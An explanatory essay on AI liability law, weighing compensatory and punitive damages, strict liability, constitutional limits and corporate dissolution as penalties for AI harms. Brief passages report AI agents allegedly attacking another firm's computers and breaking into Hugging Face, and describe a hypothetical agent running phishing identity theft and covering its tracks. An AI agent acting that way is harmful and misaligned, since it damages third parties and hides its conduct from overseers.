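# Penalties for AI Harms: When Closing a Company Is Proportionate

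## How the law makes a company pay for harm, and how it can close one

AI liability law determines who is responsible for the damage an AI system does and what consequences they face. In the United States it consists mostly of older rules that courts apply to any dangerous business. The companies most exposed to it are the frontier developers, the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People disagree about whether a developer whose AI system kills a hundred people should pay for the deaths or be closed, and whether the answer changes if the same system might have killed everyone. One view is that developers should pay for harm that a court can measure, and that only a risk of human extinction justifies closing a company. Others would close companies over much less, or would use the damages from small accidents to charge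 developers for catastrophes that could have happened but did not. A similar threshold appears in an Illinois bill that would limit developers' liability when AI kills or seriously injures 100 or more people, which Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI backed.

A California court has sentenced a company for almost that many deaths, though AI had no part in them. The utility PG&E pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire two years earlier. State law capped the fine at $10,000 a count. Fees, the cost of the prosecution and a further $50,000 for the fire itself brought the total to $4 million, according to Bloomberg's *PG&E dodges 90 years in jail for fire* (2020), and the judge remarked that a human defendant would probably have received 90 years. CBS News put the company's revenue for the previous year at $17 billion, so the sentence cost it about two hours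 of sales. (The victims' claims for compensation were a separate matter.)

### The ladder of sanctions

The mildest tool is compensatory damages, a court award equal to the victim's loss. Civil penalties are paid to the state for breaking a rule, and the state need not show what any particular victim lost. California's attorney general is seeking civil penalties from OpenAI, along with an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it). The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company's AI agents attacked another firm's computers in July 2026. Courts award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, to punish or deter.

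Punitive damages can be several times larger than compensation, as they were in a case over a 2019 crash in Florida. A Tesla using the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system went through an intersection at about 62 mph while its driver bent down to look for his phone. The car killed a 22-year-old woman and badly injured her boyfriend. Jurors held Tesla 33% responsible. They awarded $19.5 million to the woman's estate and $23.1 million to the boyfriend, then added $200 million in punitive damages, nearly five times the compensation. Tesla argued that it should owe no punitive damages because it had shown no reckless disregard for life, but a federal judge upheld the whole verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). The appeal was still pending in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby,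 filed a brief against the award (*Benavides v. Tesla Inc*, 2026).

Criminal fines come next, and they come with a conviction. Unlike a human offender, a company cannot be imprisoned. Florida's attorney general, who wants criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crime, conceded this, News From The States reported. The ladder ranks sanctions by kind and only loosely by amount. For example, PG&E's criminal fine for 84 deaths was one-fiftieth of the punitive damages against Tesla for one death and one injury.

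More severe sanctions restrict what a company may do. A government can order a product off the market or make it impossible for the company to keep offering it. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline that day, as ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, so the company suspended access for everyone.

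Loss of a licence is harsher, because it takes away the right to practise the trade. Arthur Andersen, once one of the five largest accounting firms, gave up its licence in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing an official investigation into its client Enron. Salon's *Bring back the corporate death penalty* (2026), which generally supports such measures, notes that the Supreme Court later overturned the conviction, but by then the firm was gone. This sanction works only where a company needs a licence to operate. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) treats licensing of AI development as something lawmakers might create.

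Exclusion from public contracts hurts a company in proportion to how much it sells to the state and the state's suppliers. Anthropic faced this penalty too, in a dispute over terms of use in which nobody alleged an injury. The Pentagon wanted to use its models for all lawful purposes, the company ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that a federal judge blocked that designation in August 2026, while a second designation, under another statute, remained before an appeals court. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that a Pentagon official insisted after the ruling that the company was still a designated risk for both the department and the defence industry.

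The most severe penalty is court-ordered dissolution. A corporation exists because a state has granted it a charter, and the state can take the charter back. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* allows the attorney general to ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of corporate powers. That wording is broad, but Open Casebook's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024), a teaching text, calls the remedy rare and confines it to organisations whose crimes are severe and continual. Its example is Backpage, a classified-advertising site that repeatedly ran advertisements for prostitution and child exploitation and lost its Delaware charter in 2018. An AI company that had one terrible accident would not obviously fit that description, however many people died.

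Federal agencies do most of the regulating, but the states grant corporate charters and can revoke them. In *The Case for a Federal Corporate Charter Revocation Penalty*, Noonan argues that Congress should let federal courts revoke the charters of corporations repeatedly convicted of certain crimes.

### Fault, and the limits of a company's money

Whether a developer owes damages depends first on the standard of liability. Negligence requires proof that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. In an example from van der Merwe and colleagues, researchers testing a model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes weak containment and damages millions of machines. The company may have to pay because it could have taken better precautions. Breaking a safety statute or falling short of the industry's own standards is strong evidence of negligence.

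Under strict liability, a firm that stores explosives in a town must pay for the damage if they blow up, even if it stored them impeccably. Courts reserve this rule for abnormally dangerous activities. They consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is to society, and whether it is common in the community. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably qualify, but they note that judges seldom add new activities and usually decline to apply the rule to dangerous objects that the maker has already sold. The law professor Ryan Calo similarly says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least while judges see AI as socially useful.

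Under negligence, a developer would owe nothing to the families of the hundred people who died if it had taken every reasonable precaution, or if the families could not prove its lapse. Negligence can also discourage companies from investigating their models' dangers, because an investigation creates a record that plaintiffs may later use against them. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislators either require such investigations or impose strict liability for certain risks.

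Even after a court finds a company liable, limited liability restricts how much money victims can collect from its shareholders. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so someone who buys $1,000 of shares in an AI developer loses at most $1,000, even if the company owes billions. This protection continues after the company closes. Under the Delaware Code, a shareholder of a dissolved corporation is liable for its debts only up to the amount that shareholder received when it was wound up. Limited liability does not protect owners whom victims sue for the owners' own conduct, which is why the family that owned Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, ended up paying.

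When a company cannot pay everyone it owes, bankruptcy divides what it has among them. Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019, facing thousands of lawsuits. Most named no sum, but those that did added up to more than $40 trillion, a lawyer for Purdue told the court, according to Mulvihill (2026), in *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve*. The settlement that took effect in May 2026 is worth $7.4 billion, or about two cents for every $100 claimed. Claims are not proven losses, and plaintiffs have reason to aim high, but individual victims can expect only about $8,000 to $16,000 each, and some may get nothing because they cannot find decades-old prescriptions. The federal government agreed to collect $225 million of the $8.3 billion in forfeitures, fines and penalties that Purdue had accepted.

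Bankruptcy need not kill a company. PG&E was in bankruptcy when it was taking in its $17 billion a year.

### Punishing, stopping, dissolving

People who call for an AI company to be "shut down" often conflate three acts, each of which can happen without the others: punishing the company for harm it has done, stopping a dangerous activity, and dissolving the legal entity.

| Case | Punished for past harm? | Activity stopped? | Company ended? |
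| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PG&E, 2020 | Yes, $4 million | No | No |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | No | Yes, for over two weeks | No |
| Purdue Pharma, 2026 | Yes, though mostly on paper | No, a new company took it over | Yes |
| Arthur Andersen, 2002 | Convicted, then the conviction fell | At that firm only | Yes |

The Anthropic episode is the clearest case of a government halting a company's products without dissolving the company. The government said it feared that hostile users would "jailbreak" the models, or get round their built-in safeguards. About two weeks in, it let the company release Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable was also back by 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the company, which investors had valued at $965 billion in May, was preparing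 to sell shares to the public. An order of this kind can be narrow, and the government can lift it if the danger turns out smaller than it looked, whereas Arthur Andersen's partners had no comparable way to recover their business.

In Purdue's case the reverse happened, and manufacturing continued after the company was dissolved. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7.4 Billion Purdue Pharma and Sackler Family Opioid* (2026), those operations passed to a new firm, Knoa Pharma, on the day the settlement took effect. This was deliberate, because patients still need painkillers, and the settlement attached conditions: Knoa may not market opioids, its directors have no connection with Purdue, and an independent monitor watches for drugs reaching the black market. Ending the old company also reduced its punishment. Under the sentence described in the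 U.S. Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*, Purdue could have up to $1.775 billion credited against a $2 billion forfeiture if it ceased to operate in its current form and re-emerged as a company serving the public.

The same thing could happen to an AI developer, though there would be less reason to welcome it. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file and enough computing hardware can run it. When a Delaware corporation dissolves, it may not carry on its business, but it continues to exist for at least three years to answer lawsuits, sell its property and pay its debts. A court can appoint a receiver to take charge of that property. A failed developer's weights might be the most valuable thing it has left, and a receiver trying to raise money for victims would have a strong reason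 to sell them. The buyer would then have the dangerous system, perhaps without the staff who knew its faults. Anyone who wants to dissolve a company because its model is dangerous therefore also needs an order that the weights be destroyed, locked away, or sold only on conditions like Knoa's. If the developer has already published the weights, such an order would not remove the copies other people have made.

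### Three sizes of harm

How severe a sanction should be depends partly on how large the harm is compared with the money available to pay for it. Payable harm is harm that the responsible company or its insurer can cover. For the largest developers, a hundred deaths would probably be payable. The Florida jury awarded $19.5 million against Tesla for one death. At that rate, a hundred deaths would come to just under $2 billion, about 0.2% of Anthropic's valuation in May 2026. Even if the award were tripled, the total would be below 1%. A company valued that highly can raise money against its valuation, even though the valuation is not cash. The same hundred deaths would bankrupt a small start-up, so whether a harm is payable depends on the defendant.

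Uninsurable but survivable harm exceeds what the company and any realistic insurer could pay, but leaves courts and people to use them. One example would be a pandemic that began with an AI-designed pathogen and killed millions. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a company can never pay more in damages than it has, and that judges sometimes reduce liability they consider enormous or indeterminate. Compulsory insurance would help up to a point, but insurers usually insist on a cap, and they may refuse to cover AI catastrophes that have no precedent and whose likelihood nobody can estimate. Congress created a special liability and insurance regime for civilian nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, instead of relying on ordinary lawsuits.

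Extinction-level harm is human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Afterwards there would be no plaintiff to compensate and no court able to make the company pay. Any sanction that applies only after the damage is therefore useless against this kind of harm, and the law can act only beforehand, on the basis of risk.

Harm is "finite" if it leaves humanity and a working legal system in place, so that someone can count it and compensate at least part of it. The term covers both payable harm and harm that is uninsurable but survivable, so finite harm can be very large and more than a company can afford. The American opioid epidemic, linked to more than 900,000 deaths since 1999, is finite in this sense. Purdue could not pay anywhere near what claimants asked, and one mother told the sentencing judge that the outcome was not justice. But the legal system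 was still in place, and the judge listened to victims for about five hours before passing sentence.

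## The case for penalties that match the harm

If a court can measure a harm in money, it can make the company pay that amount and impose no other penalty. People who favour this for finite harms, many of them economists or lawyers who use economics, generally want a developer to pay for all the losses its systems cause, including those that negligence law would excuse. But they object to penalties far above the harm, and most of all to closing a company whose work does more good than damage.

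Wentworth (2023), in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, explains the idea with a steam train whose sparks sometimes set a farmer's crops alight. A government could ban the train, but the railway may be worth far more than the crops. If the railway has to pay for each fire instead, it can raise its fares a little and carry on. If the fires cost more than the railway earns, it will close without anyone ordering it to. Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, would treat AI developers the same way, charging them even for deepfakes their customers make.

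### How full payment changes a company's choices

Shavell (2005) sets out the reasoning in a simple model in *Liability for Accidents*. A company spends x on care, and an accident causing harm h happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability the company pays h after every accident, so its own expected costs are also x + p(x)h, and it chooses that level of care.

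To take invented numbers, suppose an accident would do $500 million of harm and a developer has three options for the coming year:

| Spending on safeguards | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10% | $50 million | $50 million |
| $10 million | 4% | $20 million | $30 million |
| $25 million | 1.5% | $7.5 million | $32.5 million |

A developer that pays for all the harm will spend $10 million rather than $25 million, because the extra $15 million would prevent only $12.5 million of expected harm.

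Negligence can lead to the same spending on safeguards, but it gives the company no reason to consider whether the product should exist. Once the developer has spent the $10 million that reasonable care requires, it owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. Suppose the product earns $25 million a year before these costs, and safeguards and expected accidents together cost $30 million. Under negligence, the developer keeps $15 million and stays in business, although society is $5 million worse off. Under strict liability, the developer would bear that $5 million loss and withdraw the product. Shavell shows more generally that strict liability leads a company to choose both the right care and the right amount of activity, while negligence leads to too much activity.

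In *The case for AI liability*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2025) points out that when an SUV hits a pedestrian, judges ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. He predicts that courts will likewise check whether an AI company followed established safety practices, but not whether it was reasonable to build the system in the first place.

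*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) presents a model in which the best fine equals the harm if the state catches every offender. A factory that faces such a fine will dump its waste only if carting it away would cost more than the damage.

### Dividing by the chance of liability

In practice, many injurers never pay. Miceli and Stone (2010), in *The Determinants of State-Level Caps on Punitive Damages*, list the usual reasons: victims cannot prove what caused their injury, a lawsuit would cost more than the victim could win, or the injurer conceals its role. A company that expects to pay for one accident in four will treat a $50 million accident as if it cost $12.5 million, and will spend too little on safeguards.

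Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that the chance of a company escaping liability is ordinarily the only good reason to make it pay more than the harm in order to deter it. If D is the harm, P is the punitive damages, and q is the probability that a court holds the company liable, the company's expected payment for each accident is q(D + P). For that to equal the harm, the total award D + P must equal D/q, so the punitive part is P = D(1 − q)/q. With $50 million of harm and a one-in-four chance of liability, the total is $200 million, of which $150 million is punitive. On average, the company is held liable for one in every four such accidents, so it pays $200 million for $200 million of harm. If liability is certain, q is 1 and punitive damages are zero.

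The formula does not measure how badly the company behaved. Calandrillo (2012) accepts that courts should therefore award punitive damages against a company that has escaped liability before, even if it escaped by luck and did nothing outrageous, and should not impose enormous ones merely because its conduct was offensive. Polinsky and Shavell would also allow punitive damages to take away gains from malicious acts when society does not want to count those gains as benefits.

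For AI, this can mean a higher multiplier for identity theft than for a mass killing, which many people would find backwards. Weil describes an AI agent that is told by a user to start a profitable online business, then steals people's identities through phishing emails and covers its tracks. If victims trace one such theft in fifty to the developer, the award should be fifty times the loss. An AI system that kills a hundred people in one afternoon will quickly draw investigators and lawyers, so the multiplier should be close to one. It would be higher if nobody could establish whose model was involved, as might happen after an attack with an AI-designed pathogen.

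The weak point is q, the chance of liability, because there is no count of untraced accidents. If the true chance is one in four but the jury thinks it is one in ten, the award rises from $200 million to $500 million. Miceli and Stone add that larger awards attract more lawsuits, which cost money. They conclude that the best award is somewhat below D/q, and that this could justify legal caps on awards.

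### What goes wrong above that level

Suppose the developer in the table expects to pay twice the harm. Its three options now cost it $100 million, $50 million and $40 million, so it chooses the cheapest and spends $25 million on safeguards. The last $15 million of that spending prevents only $12.5 million of harm. A legal primer, *The Efficiency of the Tort System as a Mechanism for Deterrence*, makes the general point that a firm paying two dollars for each dollar of harm will spend up to two dollars to prevent one dollar of harm.

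A penalty larger than the harm can also shut down a product that does more good than harm, which is a greater loss than overspending. If the product earns $35 million a year, a developer that pays exactly for the harm has costs of $30 million and stays in business. Under double liability, its cheapest option costs $40 million, so it closes. Dissolution could overcharge by far more. At the Florida jury's rate, damages for a hundred deaths would be about 0.2% of Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. If closing the company destroyed all its value, the penalty would be nearly 500 times those damages.

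A company also needs a reason to prefer a small disaster to a large one. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974, first published 1970) calls this marginal deterrence. If the state executes people for both minor assault and murder, an attacker has nothing more to lose by killing. Similarly, a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000.

Suppose a developer will lose its charter if its system kills a hundred people. It could buy a monitoring tool that catches a runaway agent early and would limit a disaster to 100 deaths instead of 10,000. If the developer were fined for each death, the tool would cut its fine by 99%, but the tool does nothing to reduce the penalty if the company will be closed either way. Its managers also have a strong reason to hide the first hundred deaths, because admitting them ends the company and concealing them can hardly make things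 worse.

This argument is stronger against closing companies at a low threshold of harm than against closing them at all. Below the threshold, penalties can still rise with the harm, and the company has a strong reason to stay below it. Damages also stop rising in practice once they exceed what a company owns. A developer worth $10 billion can't lose more over a $200 billion disaster than over a $20 billion one.

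There is little direct evidence on how companies respond to liability or punitive damages. *The Costs and Benefits of Tort Liability* acknowledges that there are generally no data on how liability affects the care companies take. Viscusi (1998), in *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations*, compared American states with and without punitive damages on accident rates, chemical spills, medical injuries and other measures, and found no significant deterrent effect. The comparison could easily miss an effect, because a company that sells nationwide usually designs one product for every state. Miceli and Stone also cite a 2007 study by Rubin and Shepherd, in which accidental death rates fell where states demanded stronger evidence for punitive damages. These results weaken the case for large multipliers, but they are also a problem for the people who cite them, because if companies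 barely react to punitive damages, the D/q rule will not deter much either.

### AI's benefits, and the people a closure would hurt

The computer scientist Andrew Ng compares AI models to electric motors, which go into blenders, dialysis machines and guided bombs. He argues that if motor makers were held liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too weak to be useful, and the world would have fewer bombs but would also lose dialysis machines. *Stop Losing on AI Liability* quotes this argument against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill from 2024.

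Weil (2024) argues in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so building a system that creates more value than harm should still be profitable. Wentworth similarly expects that if Adobe were liable for driving licences forged with Photoshop, the program would become slightly more expensive and might be changed to recognise them. But a commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that a malicious user can do practically unlimited damage, so one extreme case could bankrupt a company whose product was worthwhile on average.

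Weil's argument also depends on the developer collecting most of the value it creates. If researchers use a model to find a new drug, patients and the drug company get most of the benefit, while the developer gets a subscription fee. A developer that pays for all the harm and receives a small share of the good may withdraw a product that society would want to keep. Vaccines have the same problem, since each vaccinated person also protects others who pay the manufacturer nothing. Kitch wrote in *Vaccines and Product Liability* in the 1980s that liability law had had "disastrous effects" on them, and in 1986 Congress created a no-fault compensation programme that took most claims out of the ordinary courts. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* concludes that excessive and unpredictable awards are especially harmful to new products with uncertain risks.

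These arguments against closing AI companies also count against making them pay damages in full. Anyone who thinks AI's wider benefits should spare a developer from dissolution has to explain why those benefits should not also reduce the damages it owes. One consistent answer is to let victims collect full damages and have the public pay for the benefits separately, through research grants or a compensation fund.

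Severe penalties also harm people who did nothing wrong. Polinsky and Shavell observe that punitive damages against a corporation often fail to punish the guilty employees and instead burden shareholders and customers. Closing an AI company would also harm its staff and the businesses that have built products on its models. Businesses that had built on Anthropic's models experienced some of this harm during Anthropic's shutdown in June 2026.

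How much weight to give the harm that closure does to customers and employees depends on what replaces the company. Customers of a closed frontier developer could move to a rival with some difficulty, and its engineers would soon find other work. A hospital that had built its record-keeping around one model would find it harder to switch. Shareholders appoint the directors and take the profits, and any corporate penalty is supposed to work through their fear of losing money.

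### What the Constitution allows

American courts have their own doctrine of proportionality, which owes little to economics and began with a case about a repainted car. In 1990 Ira Gore, a doctor in Alabama, bought a new BMW for about $40,750. About nine months later, a shop owner noticed that it had been repainted. BMW's American distributor had a policy of not telling dealers about pre-delivery repairs that cost less than 3% of the car's price. A jury put Gore's loss at $4,000 and added $4 million in punitive damages, roughly $4,000 for each of about a thousand repainted cars sold across the country. Alabama's highest court halved the punitive award.

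In *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the remaining $2 million, which was still 500 times the loss. It held that the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process forbids "grossly excessive" punishment, partly because people are entitled to fair notice of how severe a penalty might be. Courts must now consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the actual or potential harm to the plaintiff, and how it compares with the civil penalties for similar conduct.

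The U.S. Supreme Court came closer to setting a numerical limit in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003). Curtis Campbell had caused a crash in Utah that killed one man and permanently disabled another. His insurer, State Farm, could have settled for his $50,000 policy limit. Instead, it went to trial, assured Campbell and his wife that their assets were safe, and lost. Its lawyer then suggested that they put "for sale" signs on their property. State Farm eventually paid the whole judgment, but the Campbells sued over how it had treated them, and Utah's Supreme Court approved $1 million in compensatory damages and $145 million in punitive damages. The U.S. Supreme Court found the punitive award excessive. It said that few awards would satisfy due process if the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages exceeded single digits, and that the limit might be one to one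 where the compensation was already substantial.

Utah's judges had used a formula much like the economists'. They relied on testimony that State Farm would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 such cases. At that rate, D/q gives a total award of $50 billion for $1 million of harm. The justices replied that the rarity of punishment had little to do with the harm the Campbells suffered. They kept a narrow exception from *Gore*, under which a higher ratio may be justified when an injury is hard to detect. They also ruled out using a company's wealth to justify an otherwise unconstitutional award, which matters for defendants as rich as the frontier developers. An article published by the Federalist Society remarks that economists disagree about punitive damages, so perhaps it is unsurprising that the justices pay economists little attention.

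The economic and constitutional rules can therefore conflict. The formula sets the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages at (1 − q)/q, where q is the chance of liability. That ratio stays within a nine-to-one limit only if q is at least one in ten, and within a one-to-one limit only if q is at least one in two. In the $50 million example, the formula calls for three to one, or $150 million in punitive damages, but a court might allow only $50 million because the compensation is already substantial. The verdict against Tesla, at nearly five to one, could be challenged on the same ground.

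The largest of these cases followed the 1989 wreck of the tanker *Exxon Valdez*, which spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. The captain, who witnesses said had drunk at least five double vodkas, had left the bridge just before a difficult turn. Exxon spent about $3.4 billion on the clean-up, criminal penalties and settlements. A jury then added $5 billion in punitive damages, which an appeals court cut to $2.5 billion. In *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court limited the punitive award to $507.5 million, equal to the compensatory damages.

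The justices worried mainly that punitive awards were unpredictable. In one study of state trials, the median punitive award was 0.62 times the compensation, but the average was 2.9 times because a few awards were enormous. The justices chose a one-to-one ratio of punitive damages to compensation for reckless conduct that had brought the company no profit. They saw no need for extra damages to encourage lawsuits, since a disaster on that scale was bound to bring prosecutors and private plaintiffs. By the same reasoning, the multiplier for a conspicuous AI disaster is close to one.

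The Eighth Amendment prohibits excessive fines paid to the government. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man had tried to fly out of Los Angeles with $357,144 in cash without reporting it. The money was lawfully his, and the sentencing guidelines capped his fine at $5,000, but the government wanted to keep all of the cash. The Supreme Court refused because the forfeiture was grossly disproportionate to the gravity of the offence. A developer responsible for a hundred deaths would find it much harder to show that a fine was grossly disproportionate, because those deaths are far graver than a failure to report cash.

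These limits differ in whom they bind:

| Limit | What it covers | Can lawmakers change it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Due process, as in *Gore* and *State Farm* | Punitive damages in any court | No |
| One to one, as in *Exxon* | Punitive damages in federal maritime cases like that one | Yes, Congress can |
| State caps, such as Virginia's $350,000 | Punitive damages under that state's law | Yes, the state legislature can |
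| Excessive fines, as in *Bajakajian* | Fines and punitive forfeitures paid to a government | No |

Legislatures have more freedom than juries to set penalties, because companies can look up a statute in advance and see what they risk. In 1919 the Supreme Court upheld a $75 penalty that Arkansas law imposed on a railway for overcharging a passenger 66 cents, more than a hundred times the overcharge. Lawmakers could write a schedule of penalties for deaths that AI causes, and courts would probably defer to much of it.

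None of these cases concerned an order to close a company. The closest was *State Farm*, where Utah's judges had defended the $145 million partly because the insurer might have lost its business licence. The justices dismissed that as speculation. Under Maryland's standard jury instructions, which the *Exxon* opinion quotes, punitive damages should not be "designed to bankrupt or financially destroy a defendant". That rule covers only damages awarded by juries in one state. If a statute let a court revoke a developer's charter, the company would have to persuade judges to extend the principle of proportionality from damages to closure.

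### Harms that are hard to price, and awards nobody can pay

Matching a penalty to the harm requires putting a dollar value on a death. One commenter on Wentworth's proposal asked whether it would have made Boeing pay for the attacks of 11 September 2001. One reply valued each of the 3,000 deaths at about $150,000, a typical life insurance payout, and concluded that Boeing could easily have afforded it. Another pointed to a verdict over talcum powder that came to about $25 million a victim. For a hundred deaths, the first figure gives $15 million and the second $2.5 billion. Many states' wrongful death laws tend to produce lower figures, because they compensate the family's losses and leave out most of what the life was worth to the person who died.

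Courts also miss small losses spread across many people. If an AI system costs a million people $40 each, hardly any of them will sue alone. Supporters of matched penalties can answer that both problems call for more accurate penalties, for example through a higher value for a life, class actions, or a larger multiplier. That is a fair answer, but supporters who give it must accept that today's compensatory awards are often too low, and that some punitive damages that look excessive may only be making up the difference. The answer also doesn't address a company that can afford the correct penalty and kills people anyway, deliberately or repeatedly.

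The theory has a bigger problem when the company can't pay for the harm. If the developer in the table has total assets of $100 million, a $500 million accident can cost it only $100 million. Without safeguards, its expected payment is $10 million. Spending $10 million on safeguards lowers the expected payment to $4 million but raises its total expected cost to $14 million. It will therefore spend nothing on safeguards and accept a 10% chance of the accident. Weil would require insurance to narrow the gap between the harm and what the company can pay, and would use punitive damages after smaller accidents for the part that no insurer will cover.

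In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the best fine for a defendant whose wealth is less than the harm is everything the defendant has, and even that deters too little. When the harm exceeds a company's wealth, a penalty that matches the harm can therefore end the company.

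## The case for closing companies over finite harms

A company that can pay all the damages awarded against it can go on causing harm for as long as it stays profitable. People who would close companies over finite harms start from this case and give four main reasons. Some companies keep offending no matter how much they pay. Companies should not be able to buy the right to commit certain wrongs. Companies hide some harms so well that only a ruinous penalty would deter them. And a serious wrong deserves public condemnation, which damages do not provide. All four reasons depend more on how a company behaved than on how many people it killed. They could justify closing a developer that has killed nobody and sparing one whose system killed a hundred people in an unforeseeable accident.

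### Companies that keep offending

Judges imprison burglars partly because a burglar in prison cannot break into houses. Lawyers call this incapacitation. Thomas (2019), in *Incapacitating Criminal Corporations*, argues that it is relevant to companies too, though many lawyers think it is not because a company cannot be imprisoned. A court can stop a company from offending by taking away its licence, its right to do a certain kind of business, or its legal existence.

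The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, has closed telemarketing companies over finite harms. In testimony to a Senate committee, the FTC (2026) counted 175 cases against 575 companies and 449 individuals, who allegedly made billions of unwanted or deceptive calls. It said it had shut down violators' businesses and collected nearly $400 million. One robocall does almost no harm, and hardly anyone would sue over it, so private lawsuits alone are unlikely to stop the callers.

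The FTC pursues individuals as well as companies because the owner of a closed call centre can register another company. Ecommerce Empire Builders allegedly promised customers millions in profits that never came, and the FTC obtained an order banning both the business and its owner from selling business opportunities. Engineers from a closed AI developer could also regroup, but they would first have to raise a lot of money for computing hardware.

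It is harder to say how many offences are too many. The *Model Corporate Charter Revocation Act*, a draft law from the campaign group Free Speech For People, would let citizens sue to revoke a company's charter after three felonies in ten years. A fixed number is harsher on large companies. Suppose every group of 1,000 employees has a 1% chance of committing a felony each year. A company with 100,000 employees would commit about ten in a decade, while a company with 1,000 would probably commit none, even though its employees are no more honest.

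If a company repeats an offence after a court has ordered it to change, that is a better sign that it won't stop. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) already raises fines for companies that break a court order or repeat similar misconduct within ten years.

### Wrongs that should not have a price

Suppose a developer earns $3 billion a year from a product that it knows will kill a hundred people a year, and pays $2 billion in damages for their deaths. It keeps $1 billion and continues selling the product. The victims never agreed to this bargain, though an economist may call it a good result if the damages reflect the full value of the lives. A company that decides in advance to kill people and pay the damages is doing something worse than misjudging a risk.

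Carmakers and builders also know that their work will kill people every year, and hardly anyone wants to close all of them. The argument therefore has to be narrower and apply, for example, to a company that knows about a particular defect, could fix it, and decides that paying for the deaths is cheaper. Similarly, the sentencing guidelines let judges base a company's fine on the losses it caused only to the extent that it caused them intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. By that reasoning, ten deaths from a fault that managers left unfixed to save money are worse than a hundred from a fault they could not have found.

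Even for such a company, closure isn't the obvious remedy, because a court can order it to stop selling the product and can take away the profit. The case for closing the company becomes much stronger if it disobeys the order, because it is then treating the fine for disobedience as another business expense.

### Harm that companies hide

Polinsky and Shavell's formula, which divides the harm by the chance of liability, can itself lead to closure. If a company hides its role in $50 million of harm so well that its chance of being held liable is one in 500, the award is $25 billion, which few companies could survive. The highest multiplier in the sentencing guidelines' ordinary fine rules is far lower, at four, which by the same formula is enough only if at least one offence in four leads to a conviction.

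A company might hide a failed safety test or a break-in by one of its agents, though it could not hide an AI system killing a hundred people in public. Victims may also have reasons not to sue. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face worked with OpenAI on the repairs instead of suing. Slabe considers this a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry (*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, 2026).

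A ruinous penalty for a harm that can be hidden makes hiding it more tempting. One solution is to impose that penalty for the concealment instead. A developer would then have to pay for a hundred deaths it reported, but would risk its charter only if it hid them. This also partly answers the objection that a closure threshold gives managers a reason to cover up the first hundred deaths. Once a cover-up has begun, it helps only if confessing late still brings a lighter penalty than being caught.

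The guidelines contain a mild version of this. Every company starts with five "culpability" points. It gains three for obstructing justice, and loses five for promptly reporting its own offence, cooperating and accepting responsibility. If nothing else changes the score, the maximum fine for a company that obstructs is sixteen times the maximum for one that earns the full reduction. *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2022), the commission's review of thirty years of cases, found that only 1.5% of companies sentenced under these rules earned it. Prosecutors may have declined to prosecute other companies that reported, so the share of offending companies that come forward could be higher.

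### Public condemnation

In Slabe's view, damages only move money between two parties, without establishing whether anyone did wrong. One developer might pay $2 billion for carelessly killing a hundred people, and another might pay the same amount for breaking a contract. A criminal conviction would distinguish the first case from the second. Noonan adds that current corporate sentences do not meet the public's need for retribution, and would reserve charter revocation for morally serious crimes that do great social damage.

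Sceptics object that a company cannot feel disgrace. Slabe answers that a conviction affects the people behind the company, because shareholders can lose money and officers can lose their careers and reputations. Salon's columnist, who opposes executing people, supports dissolving corporations because they are not human.

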